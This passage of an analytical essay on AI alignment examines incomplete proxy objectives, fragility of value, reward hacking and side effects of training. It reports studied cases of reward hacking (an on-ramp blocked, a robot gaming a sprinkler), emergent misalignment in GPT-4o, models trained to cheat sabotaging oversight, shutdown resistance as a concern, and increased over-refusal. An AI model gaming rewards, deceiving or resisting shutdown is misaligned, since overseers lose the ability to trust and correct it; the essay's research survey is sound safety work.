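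A simple way to model essential variables is to multiply them. Suppose the value of the recommendation system is the product of its four variables instead of their sum. If well-being falls to zero, the product is zero however high the others are. Starting with every variable at 1 is better than that outcome, even though the best state has them all at 5. Oxygen in the air is essential in this way, since people can't replace it with more of anything else. When a robot might remove something essential, the present only has to contain enough of it to be better than a world with none.

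Actual Balance is surprisingly hard to satisfy when true utility is a sum. In the recommendation example, if only well-being is at zero, the other three variables can each reach 5.77, for a total of 17.3. If all four variables start at 4, their total is 16, which is too low to satisfy Actual Balance. The robot still causes a loss in that case, because it lowers the total to 14.1.

The difference arises because Actual Balance concerns states with one omitted variable at its minimum, while the robot drives all of them to their minimums. For a loss, it is enough that the present is better than every feasible state in which *all* the omitted variables are at their minimum. Neth sometimes explains Actual Balance in these terms. For the recommendation system, this weaker condition requires a total above 14.1 instead of 17.3.

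The gap widens with more variables. If there are 100 and the proxy includes only one, Actual Balance requires the present to exceed 99.5 percent of the best total, while the weaker condition requires only 10 percent. Actual Balance is therefore a modest assumption when some omitted variable is essential, but when every variable is replaceable it requires the present to be nearly optimal, so the weaker condition is more useful.

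Neth connects Actual Balance with Chesterton's fence, on the grounds that there is some reason for the way things are. For essential variables, a simpler argument may be enough. A society that has lasted for centuries must have kept each of the things it needs for survival above a fatal level, whether or not anyone chose those levels well. This argument doesn't cover variables that improve life but aren't necessary for survival, such as beauty, where the evidence from choices and customs matters more.

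### What happens before the final state

Theorem 1 describes where the robot ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Neth points out that we can't say anything about the speed without further assumptions about the route. In the recommendation example, a robot that stopped after using the spare budget would leave people much better off than before. So even if the present is very good, a robot with an incomplete proxy could still improve people's lives for years.

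Stopping at the right time is difficult. Neth considers running a system until things start to get worse and then switching it off. This requires people to notice the decline, which may come long after the system's actions, and to work out that the system caused it rather than a natural disaster or other people. The system also has to let them switch it off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the problem disappears if the robot keeps every omitted variable at its present level and the proxy values the remaining variables as people do. Any rise in the proxy then raises true utility by the same amount. With each variable starting at 4, the recommendation system would finish at 19.7 instead of 14.1. They also prove that a human who keeps changing the proxy can reach the best possible state if the robot holds the other variables constant between changes. Neth replies that this may be impossible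 when nobody can measure those variables, which is why people use proxies.

The model also leaves out some proxies, such as those that include every variable but give them the wrong weights. Theorem 1 does not apply to these, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyses them separately. The theorem can apply to a proxy that merely correlates with what people want, as Neth notes.

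### Directed pushes and random changes

These theorems don't show that random changes are harmful, because the robot chooses each change for its effect on the proxy, so the changes keep pushing in a consistent direction.

In the recommendation example, if all four variables start at 4, small random changes that are equally likely to go up or down have no effect on average, because true utility is a plain sum. The robot's directed push from the same start ends in a loss of 1.9 points. A directed push does harm through competition for resources, whereas balanced random changes do harm on average only if the value function curves downwards, so evidence for one kind of harm isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

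*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which random behaviour is safe but skilled pursuit of the wrong goal is catastrophic. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result when a system's behaviour reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want. The paper treats this as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The *primordial value* is the best expected result when a highly capable system optimises a goal that contains no information about what people want. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

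The present therefore has to be better than the world that a capable system would create in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. This is a low standard if, as they assume, such worlds are worth close to nothing. In their example, a humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there if an untrained neural network controls its joints, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it.

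Random behaviour is safe in this example because the robot can't do much, so the example doesn't show that large random changes to the world are harmless. Someone who turned the valves of a chemical plant at random could do great damage without any skill. Marklund and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict the harm premise, which is about changes to the things people value, not random movements by a machine.

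Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain for a highly capable system to stay above the threshold. Their lower limit has this form:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × gap

Attainability is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might be in. The figure used is the one for the easiest outcome. The gap measures, in bits, how far the threshold is above the results of optimising an uninformed goal. Suppose those results are worth 0.01 on a scale where 1 is the best, and attainability is one in a million. If the threshold is 0.1, the goal must contain at least 0.2 million bits of information. The minimum rises to 2.3 million bits for a threshold of 0.5 and 5.5 million for a threshold of 0.9. The better the present is, the more a designer has to specify to keep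 a powerful system from making it worse.

Even 5.5 million bits is less than a megabyte, which wouldn't be hard to supply. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the real requirement is impractically large because they expect safe outcomes to be far rarer than these numbers imply. Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by letting a system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People generalise much more widely. Someone who learns that a community dislikes polluted rivers can guess that it would dislike polluted lakes.

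## The connection with the fragility of value

A goal can contain millions of bits of information about what people want and still leave out something important. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a single gap like this could destroy nearly all the value of the future. He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals in reliable detail.

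One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but no dislike of repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. He thinks most goal-seeking minds would do something similar, because they would explore only as long as it was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a quirk of how our species evolved.

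Yudkowsky also imagined a mind that wants to feel that it has made discoveries and helped friends but doesn't care whether it really has, so it produces only the feelings. An unconscious system might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he wasn't sure that such a system is possible. He claimed that more than one human value is this important, but not that all of them are.

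### Errors in a description and changes in the world

The fragility thesis is easy to confuse with the harm premise, but they concern different things.

| | Harm premise | Fragility of value |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The level of something people value | A description of what people value |
| What has to happen next | Nothing | A system optimises the world for the faulty description |
| Standard of comparison | The present | The best that the future could have been |

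When a system optimises for a description of what people want, an error in the description can cause a much larger change in the world. If the staff of an office like 21 °C best and an engineer enters 22 °C by mistake, a good controller will make the room only 1 degree too warm. But leaving out air quality, as the energy-saving controller does, removes just one term from the formula and can make the air as bad as the building allows.

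*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives a more extreme case. Putting a minus sign in front of a description of values is about the smallest edit possible, yet a system that optimises for the result will bring about the worst outcome it can reach. The note adds that small errors usually have small effects. For example, when value has one smooth peak, a slight error in the description moves the peak only slightly.

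Yudkowsky judged possible futures by human values, not by how closely they resembled the present. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, as long as their values descended from human ones.

A future can also miss out on most of the value that was possible and still be better than the present. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers moral views on which value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. It estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On such a view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, but would still be enormously better than today's world. Evidence that most futures fall far short of the best is therefore not evidence that they are worse than the present. Yudkowsky's examples are more relevant to the harm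 premise, because a future worth almost nothing is worse than any present that is worth something.

### Sums and products

Whether one missing component ruins everything depends on how the components combine. Suppose ten variables, each scored from 0 to 1, all stand at 0.9, and one then falls to 0. If overall value is their average, it drops only from 0.9 to 0.81, because a lot of one thing can make up for a lack of another. If overall value is their product, it drops to 0, because each variable limits what the others are worth.

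| Change | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| One variable rises to 1 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| One variable falls to 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| One variable falls to 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| All ten fall to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Losing one of ten variables entirely lowers their average by a tenth but makes their product zero. A slight decline in all ten is a little worse than that loss when measured by the average, but much better when measured by the product.

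If an unguided change is equally likely to leave one variable anywhere between 0 and 1, it has a nine in ten chance of doing harm under either rule, because nine-tenths of the range is below the present level. The rule does affect the expected loss, which is about 4 percent of overall value under the average and 44 percent under the product.

Whether a random change lowers a product on average depends on how the variables move together. If each of the ten variables independently moves up or down by 0.1, the product falls 62 percent of the time, but its expected value stays at 0.35 because the gains are larger on average than the losses. If all ten move up or down together, its expected value rises to 0.55. If five rise and five fall, the product drops to 0.33. So if value is multiplicative, the most worrying systems are those that raise some variables at the expense of others, as a robot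 with a limited budget and an incomplete proxy does.

### Which goods add up and which are necessary

Some goods seem to add up, as with the charity's mosquito nets. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe views that treat the whole future this way, with each parcel of resources adding to the total independently of the others. Other goods, such as oxygen, seem to be necessary conditions, and many people would agree with Yudkowsky that a universe without consciousness has no value, whatever else it contains.

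Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a world's value might depend on happiness, autonomy and diversity multiplied together. A world of happy and free clones could be far from ideal, and so could a world of happy, varied drones engineered to serve. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain. They think that person's wellbeing might be closer to the median than to that of the best lives.

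This is plausible, but it supports a milder claim than Yudkowsky's thesis, because a person in chronic pain can still have a life well worth living. If the pain lowers one factor from 0.9 to 0.4, the product falls by a little over half. Multiplying the factors gives a worthless future only if one of them can fall so low that nothing else matters.

It isn't obvious that novelty is such a factor. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that theories of wellbeing which give similar advice today could give very different advice to a technologically advanced civilisation. If wellbeing includes knowledge and friendship, a future full of machines in constant bliss loses almost everything of value. On the view that only the quality of experience matters, a rich and varied future might be wasteful, and the endlessly replayed experience in Yudkowsky's example could be close to ideal.

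Value might also multiply within communities and add up across them. Suppose there are a hundred towns, and each town's value is the product of ten variables at 0.9. If an accident reduces one variable to zero in one town, the total falls by 1 percent. If every town uses a system whose objective has the same gap, and each loses the same variable, the total falls to zero. A gap in a widely copied objective can therefore do far more damage than the same gap in a single system.

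Multiplication also makes very good futures rare. In a simple model from *No Easy Eutopia*, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but each extra factor halves their expected product. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent of them scores about 0.48.

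The model applies to futures that nobody steers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the same series, warns against concluding that good futures are unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people design them.

### Proofs that catastrophic proxies exist

Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a description of values must be to rule out disaster. In their set-up, researchers train a powerful agent, test whether its values are close enough to human ones, and deploy it if it passes. As the agent's optimising power grows, the states it scores highest become more probable. Cross and colleagues call a proxy for human values *catastrophic* if optimising it with unlimited power would reduce expected human value to its lowest possible level, regardless of the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation.

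Their example for a world with a finite number of states is a railway junction with two switches and two approaching trains.

| Outcome | Human score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent agrees with people about three out of four outcomes, but with enough power it will almost certainly cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people give no state a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one disagreement. A junction with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 settings, so a test that tolerates one disagreement in a million would still be too lax.

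The result is more reassuring if people regard many states as perfect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and that people give the states at least three different scores. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about at least 101 states. If it correctly gave the top score to even one perfect state, the agent might choose that state, so disaster wouldn't be certain. The standard for a catastrophic proxy is strict, though. A proxy that gives the top score to 100 perfect states and one disaster doesn't count as catastrophic, even though the agent might still choose the disaster.

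The danger also depends on optimising power. In one of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe, the probability of each state is proportional to:

starting probability × e^(k × agent's score)

where k is the optimising power. If all four outcomes at the junction start out equally likely, expected human value is 0.50. It is 0.49 when k is 1, 0.26 when k is 10 and 0.006 when k is 50. An agent with a catastrophic proxy can therefore be almost harmless while it is weak.

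For this reason, Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as *quantilizers*. A quantilizer picks at random from a top-scoring share of its options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. If an agent wrongly gives the top score to one disastrous option out of 1,000, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent will choose it only one time in a hundred.

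When the world can vary continuously, as temperature does, the test sets a tolerance and requires that disagreements larger than the tolerance be rare. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass no matter how small the tolerance or how rare the disagreements must be. Their proxy is essentially a copy of the human value function with a very thin spike added at the worst state. In the office, the controller would agree with the staff about every temperature except those in a tiny interval around the coldest one possible, which would get the top score. It is hard to see why training would produce such a controller, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy isn't particularly natural.

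They also consider an agent that cares about every attribute people care about but makes different trade-offs between them. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states where raising one attribute requires lowering another. When the possible attribute levels are bounded, some agent of this kind pushes human value down to a given level if and only if some state on the frontier is that bad.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. It can serve more meals by buying cheaper ingredients. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and a proxy can favor this point even though it gives satisfaction some weight. The agent still ends up on the frontier, so it couldn't have had more of both. Cross and colleagues also think a proxy of this kind would bring about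 the worst possible state only if the set of possible states were unusual.

In the earlier recommendation example, where the squares of four variables can add up to at most 100, the loss depends heavily on how true utility combines the variables. The frontier includes a state with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero. This state scores 10 out of a possible 20 if true utility is the sum of the variables, and zero out of a possible 625 if it is their product. But a proxy has to be badly wrong to lead there. Optimizing a proxy that adds up the variables but counts revenue twice gives a sum of 18.9, a loss of about 5.5 percent, and a product of 408, a loss of about 35 percent.

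Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that probability would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy that passes the test. They consider assuming that training favours simple functions, but each function's probability would then depend heavily on the measure of simplicity.

### Are real errors likely to be fatal?

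Sceptics of the fragility thesis doubt that real errors would resemble Yudkowsky's examples. Someone listing human values might forget consciousness, just as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils. A machine learning system trained on thousands of faces is unlikely to leave out the nostrils, though it may get their shape slightly wrong. If AI systems learn human values in a similar way, their errors may also be slight, and the future they create could be wonderful, even if not the best possible.

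One reply is that a system can be right about typical cases and wrong about extreme ones. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, they often get strange patterns and noise instead of a perfect picture of, say, a cat. An optimiser does a similar search for the highest-scoring future. Sceptics answer that networks trained on richer data than still images would probably make fewer such mistakes. That may be right, but it would be hard to confirm before giving a system a great deal of power.

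People also disagree about what counts as a small error. An AI system may treat two outcomes as almost the same when they seem very different to a person. Value could therefore be robust to errors that are small by human standards but fragile to errors that are small by the system's.

Others argue that fragility measures how sensitive the outcome is to a particular kind of error in a particular situation, so whether value is fragile depends on what happens after the error. A flawed description of what people care about does more damage in a system that always takes the top-scoring option than in a quantilizer, which picks at random from among the high-scoring options. It also matters whether people can still correct the system. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people fix its errors faster than those errors do damage.

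A defender of the simpler question can ask whether, among the states a system can reach, the one it scores highest is also good by human standards. This separates errors in the description from other problems, such as how quickly people notice a mistake. The answer still depends on the situation, because the situation determines which states the system can reach. If those states differ only in ways that people hardly care about, even a poor description will do little harm.

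How strongly a system optimises probably matters most when its values are close to human ones. Even a weak effort to make paperclips would produce almost nothing that people want, because paperclips and human flourishing have so little in common. A system with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness would usually behave like a helpful one, and the difference might become serious only when it searched through extreme options.

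Some values aren't fragile. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would have no complaint about a lifeless universe full of paperclips. Human values could also do well under an AI with different goals if it needed few resources for those goals and gave some weight to what people want. It is less clear that having several powerful systems would help. If each lacked a different essential value, the world might be divided among several kinds of worthless future.

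### How the two claims support each other

The harm premise can be true even when value isn't fragile. Suppose discomfort in the office is the square of the distance from the ideal 21 °C. A random change of 5 degrees from the ideal adds 25 points of discomfort, but a controller mistakenly set to 22 °C adds only 1. Large changes to the world are harmful here, but a small error in the description of what people want does little damage.

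Value can also be fragile when random changes don't tend to be harmful. Suppose value is the product of ten variables, one of which is already zero. Value is then zero, so no change can reduce it, and restoring the missing variable increases it.

The model with five random factors shows the same thing less starkly. A society at the median score, about 0.009, would be better off half the time if all five factors were redrawn at random, and its expected score would more than triple. A society with every factor at 0.9 would score 0.59, and a random redraw would help it only about once in 4,600 times. Good states are equally rare in both cases, so the fragility of value can't replace evidence that the present state is good.

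When the present is good, the fragility of value makes the harm from random changes more serious. If everything else depends on some omitted variable, a single bad change to it can outweigh any number of gains. This supports the magnitude version of the harm premise in particular.

If random changes to the things people care about tend to be harmful, then keeping omitted variables near their present levels should make a system with an incomplete description of those things less dangerous. But such a system would also give up any future that requires those variables to change, and by Yudkowsky's standard, the best futures may be among those.

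## When omitted variables change for the better

A serious objection to the harm premise is that a system can improve things by accident. A system with an incomplete objective isn't designed to avoid the settings that people like, so it won't necessarily shift the omitted variables the wrong way. If its designers chose a sensible objective, the actions that serve it may also serve other things people value. Printing, railways and electric light changed many things that their inventors weren't thinking about, and few people would want to go back. Someone who presumed that by-products are harmful would have had a reason to oppose all three.

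An omitted variable can improve when it is a means to the objective. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to look after workers' health, because sick workers produce less. This benefit lasts as long as the owner needs those workers.

The variable and the objective may instead share a cause. If the owners of an office fit double glazing to save energy, the office also gets quieter. Quiet doesn't save any energy, so this benefit depends on the owners choosing double glazing. If they turned the heating off instead, they would save energy but the office would be just as noisy as before.

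The variable may also have started at a bad setting, so that a steady change in the right direction helps for a long time. Suppose an office is at 9 °C and waste heat from new machines warms it by 1 degree a year. The staff benefit for twelve years, until the room reaches the ideal temperature of 21 °C. After another twelve years of warming, the room is at 33 °C, as far from the ideal as it was at the start.

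### Complements and trade-offs

An omitted variable is a *complement* to the objective if the actions that raise the objective also improve the variable. The two are in a *trade-off* if improving one takes resources from the other.

The mathematical results about incomplete proxies mostly concern trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that omitted variables fall to their minimum assumes that lowering any of them frees up resources. Lowering workers' health doesn't free up resources if it costs more in lost output than it saves. The proof doesn't cover such cases, and neither do the balance conditions that Neth combines with it.

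But a complement can turn into a trade-off. Suppose the factory owner can buy units of health for the workforce, in the form of clinics, breaks and safer machines, at a cost of 8 each. If h units add 20h − h² to the value of the factory's output, the owner's profit from health is:

20h − h² − 8h

Profit is highest when the workers' health, h, is 6, so the owner improves it if it starts at 4 and cuts it if it starts at 8. If robots then take over half of the work, health adds only half as much to output, and the most profitable level falls to 2.

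The owner doesn't consider the workers' own wishes in this calculation, so their health improves while the owner depends on it and declines when a cheaper substitute arrives. The objection is therefore weaker for very capable systems, which have more options and so more substitutes for whatever they needed from people. It remains fairly strong for systems that will depend on people for a long time.

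### How a helpful link can break

A link can also break because a system finds an unusual way to score well. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this kind of failure by comparison with a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is *correlated* if its score and the true score tend to rise and fall together across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true score than the base policy.

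This definition suits the harm premise because it compares the outcome with what people already had. It also excludes scores that were never a sensible guide to what people want. If a designer rewards a system for doing the opposite of what people want, a bad outcome is unsurprising.

In one of the tests, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road network with human drivers. The true score depends on everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Speed and short commutes are complements in the kinds of traffic that human drivers normally produce. But the system that optimised average speed learned to block a motorway on-ramp, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

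Laidlaw and colleagues ran four other tests. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political downsides of some lockdown decisions. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. In the chatbot test, a small model of human preferences supplies the proxy score and a larger model supplies the true score. Finally, a robot that waters tomatoes gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

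The table gives the true score in each test, where higher is better. The limited optimisation column shows the best result when training also penalised the system for departing from the base policy.

| Test | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised within limits | Trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
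| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All five proxies were correlated with the true score under the base policy. Optimising them freely always gave worse results than the base policy, but optimising them within limits always improved on it. In the traffic and glucose tests, limited optimisation achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true score, but in the pandemic test it achieved only about a fifth.

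These results show that a link can reverse, but they don't show how often this happens, because earlier researchers had already used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators as examples of reward hacking. The results with limits are also somewhat optimistic, because the table reports the penalty strength that gave the best true score. A designer who can't measure the true score would have to choose the strength some other way.

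Laidlaw and colleagues do prove a guarantee that depends on how far the system departs from the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and true scores. D measures how much the system's situations and actions differ from those under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy gain is 0.8 and D is 1, the true gain is at least 0.25. If the proxy gain is 1 but D is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, which doesn't rule out a loss.

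It matters that D covers situations as well as actions. Suppose a system gives diabetic patients slightly less insulin at each moment than the base policy does. Its actions are close to the base policy's, but the small reductions add up, and the patients' glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises true utility near the starting point. He notes that some proxies aren't locally valid, so optimising them does harm from the outset. Early benefits are therefore good evidence about small changes but much weaker evidence about what happens when a system optimises harder.

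### Social media feeds

Real systems have both good and bad by-products. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, such as replying and retweeting. How a tweet made people feel was an omitted variable. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured how the ranking affected those feelings in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

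Over about two weeks in February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all of the tweets in random order. The table compares the algorithm's choices with the most recent tweets.

| What users reported | Difference, in standard deviations |
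|---|---|
| Anger they felt | +0.27 |
| Anxiety they felt | +0.12 |
| Sadness they felt | +0.09 |
| Happiness they felt | +0.12 |
| Opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Opinion of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Most of these changes look unwelcome, but happiness rose too, and users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. The effects are modest and may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

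The researchers had expected users to feel happier and *less* angry, sad or anxious. Platforms keep the versions of an algorithm that bring users back, and pleasant feelings ought to do that. The factory owner has a similar reason for looking after workers. Users did become happier, but the researchers were wrong about the other three emotions, presumably because anger can also keep people engaged.

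Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Users felt less anger, and fewer of the tweets were hostile. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Many people would dislike that by-product, even though the objective was better.

In a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. They compared the values in people's feeds with the values they said they held, such as tradition, security and caring for others. They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. The posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well,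 with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated slightly negatively with theirs, at −0.15.

The correlation was much more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans. The algorithm also promoted values such as tradition and security, and demoted others such as caring and the protection of nature.

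Epstein and colleagues' data suggest why one form of engagement can be a complement and another a trade-off. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that conflicted with their values, probably because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement in the study, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm might therefore show people more posts they disagree with, which would draw more angry replies and lead it to show them still more. Epstein and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether this loop causes the mismatch.

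### Language models

Training an AI system for one task can change how it behaves in others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

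It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious answers 20 percent of the time, up from 0 percent before the extra training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach people about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions.

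*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, identifies a likely shared cause. The researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad answers and found a pattern that is usually active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original model made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made such answers rarer. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and training it to write bad code may strengthen a character who also behaves badly in other situations.

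Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that differed in only 5 percent of their training. For one of them, that 5 percent consisted of conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. This model did better than the other on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health and significantly worse on one, and it averaged 11.3 percentage points higher across all 19. It scored 0.40 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.14 for the other model.

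In a separate experiment, the researchers used conversations from many fields and varied only the reward. Rewarding good conduct significantly improved scores on 7 of 10 tests, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations significantly improved none. The model rewarded for good conduct also refused more everyday requests (2.7 percent instead of 1.5 percent), which some people would count as a small harmful side effect.

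Jagadeesh and colleagues work for OpenAI and were testing its models, so independent results are useful. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model to respond well to requests involving either harassment or illegal acts. The model then became safer on a broad range of requests, including kinds the researchers had removed from its training.

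These improvements are only partly accidental, because both teams rewarded or demonstrated good conduct and hoped it would spread. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports an improvement that is closer to a pure by-product. Training on mathematics raised a model's score on a coding test from 58.5 to 82.9, although the training set contained almost no programming problems. The model probably got better at reasoning, which helped with both mathematics and coding.

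Models with nearly the same scores in mathematics and coding differed widely in the quality of their open-ended answers, scoring from 29.9 to 61.2 on one benchmark. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes some harmful side effects of training for answers that a computer can check. Models become less willing to decline a question, worse at judging how confident to be, and less faithful in following instructions.

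In several of these experiments, the omitted variables moved in the same direction as the behaviour that researchers rewarded. This gives some reason for optimism about well-chosen objectives, but less about objectives that a system can satisfy by cheating. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, though they didn't become broadly malicious.

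### Economic growth and life expectancy

Economic growth may be the largest example of a beneficial by-product. Firms pursue profit rather than longer lives, yet average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, from a little over 30 years to more than 70. All three ways by-products can help probably played a part. Employers needed healthy workers, advances in chemistry served both industry and medicine, and life expectancy was very low to begin with.

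But people acted to reduce the harms of growth as they noticed them. In the 1840s, life expectancy in the great industrial and trading cities of Manchester and Liverpool was below 30, compared with about 40 in England as a whole. Reformers noticed the filth and disease and campaigned for sewers and clean water. Later generations passed laws on factory safety and air pollution. Growth helped to pay for these measures, but people chose them to protect health.

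The rise in life expectancy therefore suggests that a powerful process with a narrow objective can turn out well when people notice its harms and can correct them. It is poor evidence that unguided changes are beneficial. It is also less reassuring when corrections are slow, since many people in Manchester died before the city had sewers.

### Why the cases don't give a frequency

The measured cases are too skewed a sample for estimating how often by-products do harm. Harms need fixing, so researchers have more reason to look for them. Benefits are also easy to miss, since nobody complains when an office gets quieter. Companies, however, have an interest in publishing results that make their own products look good.

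Milli and colleagues reduced one source of bias by registering their hypotheses before collecting any data and reporting all 26 outcomes. But they asked about three unpleasant emotions and only one pleasant one. All four increased, so the three-to-one ratio reflects their choice of questions more than the frequency of harm.

The cases are much better evidence about causes. They show that harm isn't inevitable and give examples of what can link a by-product to an objective. Where nobody knows of such a link, the presumption of harm still has to be based on how good the present setting is.

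### The value of being able to undo changes

Sewers and clean-air laws correct bad changes, but they are expensive. Sometimes people can simply undo a bad change, and then there is much less reason to presume that random changes are harmful.

Take the earlier example of the room at 20 °C whose value is −(T − 21)², where a random change of 1 degree gains 1 point or loses 3, for an average loss of 1. If the staff can immediately undo a bad change at no cost, they keep the gain and cancel the loss. The average is then:

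½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = +0.5

The same calculation works for other temperatures and changes.

| Starting temperature | Size of change | Average if nobody can undo it | Average if staff undo bad changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 1 °C | −1 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 1 °C | −1 | +0.5 |
| 20 °C | 5 °C | −25 | 0 |
| 5 °C | 5 °C | −25 | +67.5 |

If people can undo any change completely and without any loss, the average effect of random changes can never be negative. How often changes are harmful hardly matters, because people can try many bad ones to find a good one. Concavity makes random changes harmful on average only when people have to live with the results.

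However, undoing bad changes usually takes effort and rarely works every time. In the room at 20 °C, the average gain disappears if the effort counts as a loss of 1 point per bad change, or if the staff undo only two-thirds of bad changes. Delay also reduces the gain. If the points count per year and a good change lasts ten years, the average is positive only if the staff undo bad changes within about three years and four months.

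It also matters whether people can undo changes one at a time. Suppose a system changes the temperature of ten rooms, all at 20 °C, by 1 degree each. Each room is equally likely to get warmer or cooler, independently of the others. A room that improves adds 1 point, and a room that gets worse subtracts 3. If the staff can correct each room separately, the average gain is 5 points. If they can only keep or cancel all ten changes together, the changes are worth keeping only when at least eight rooms have improved, and the average gain falls to about 0.16 points.

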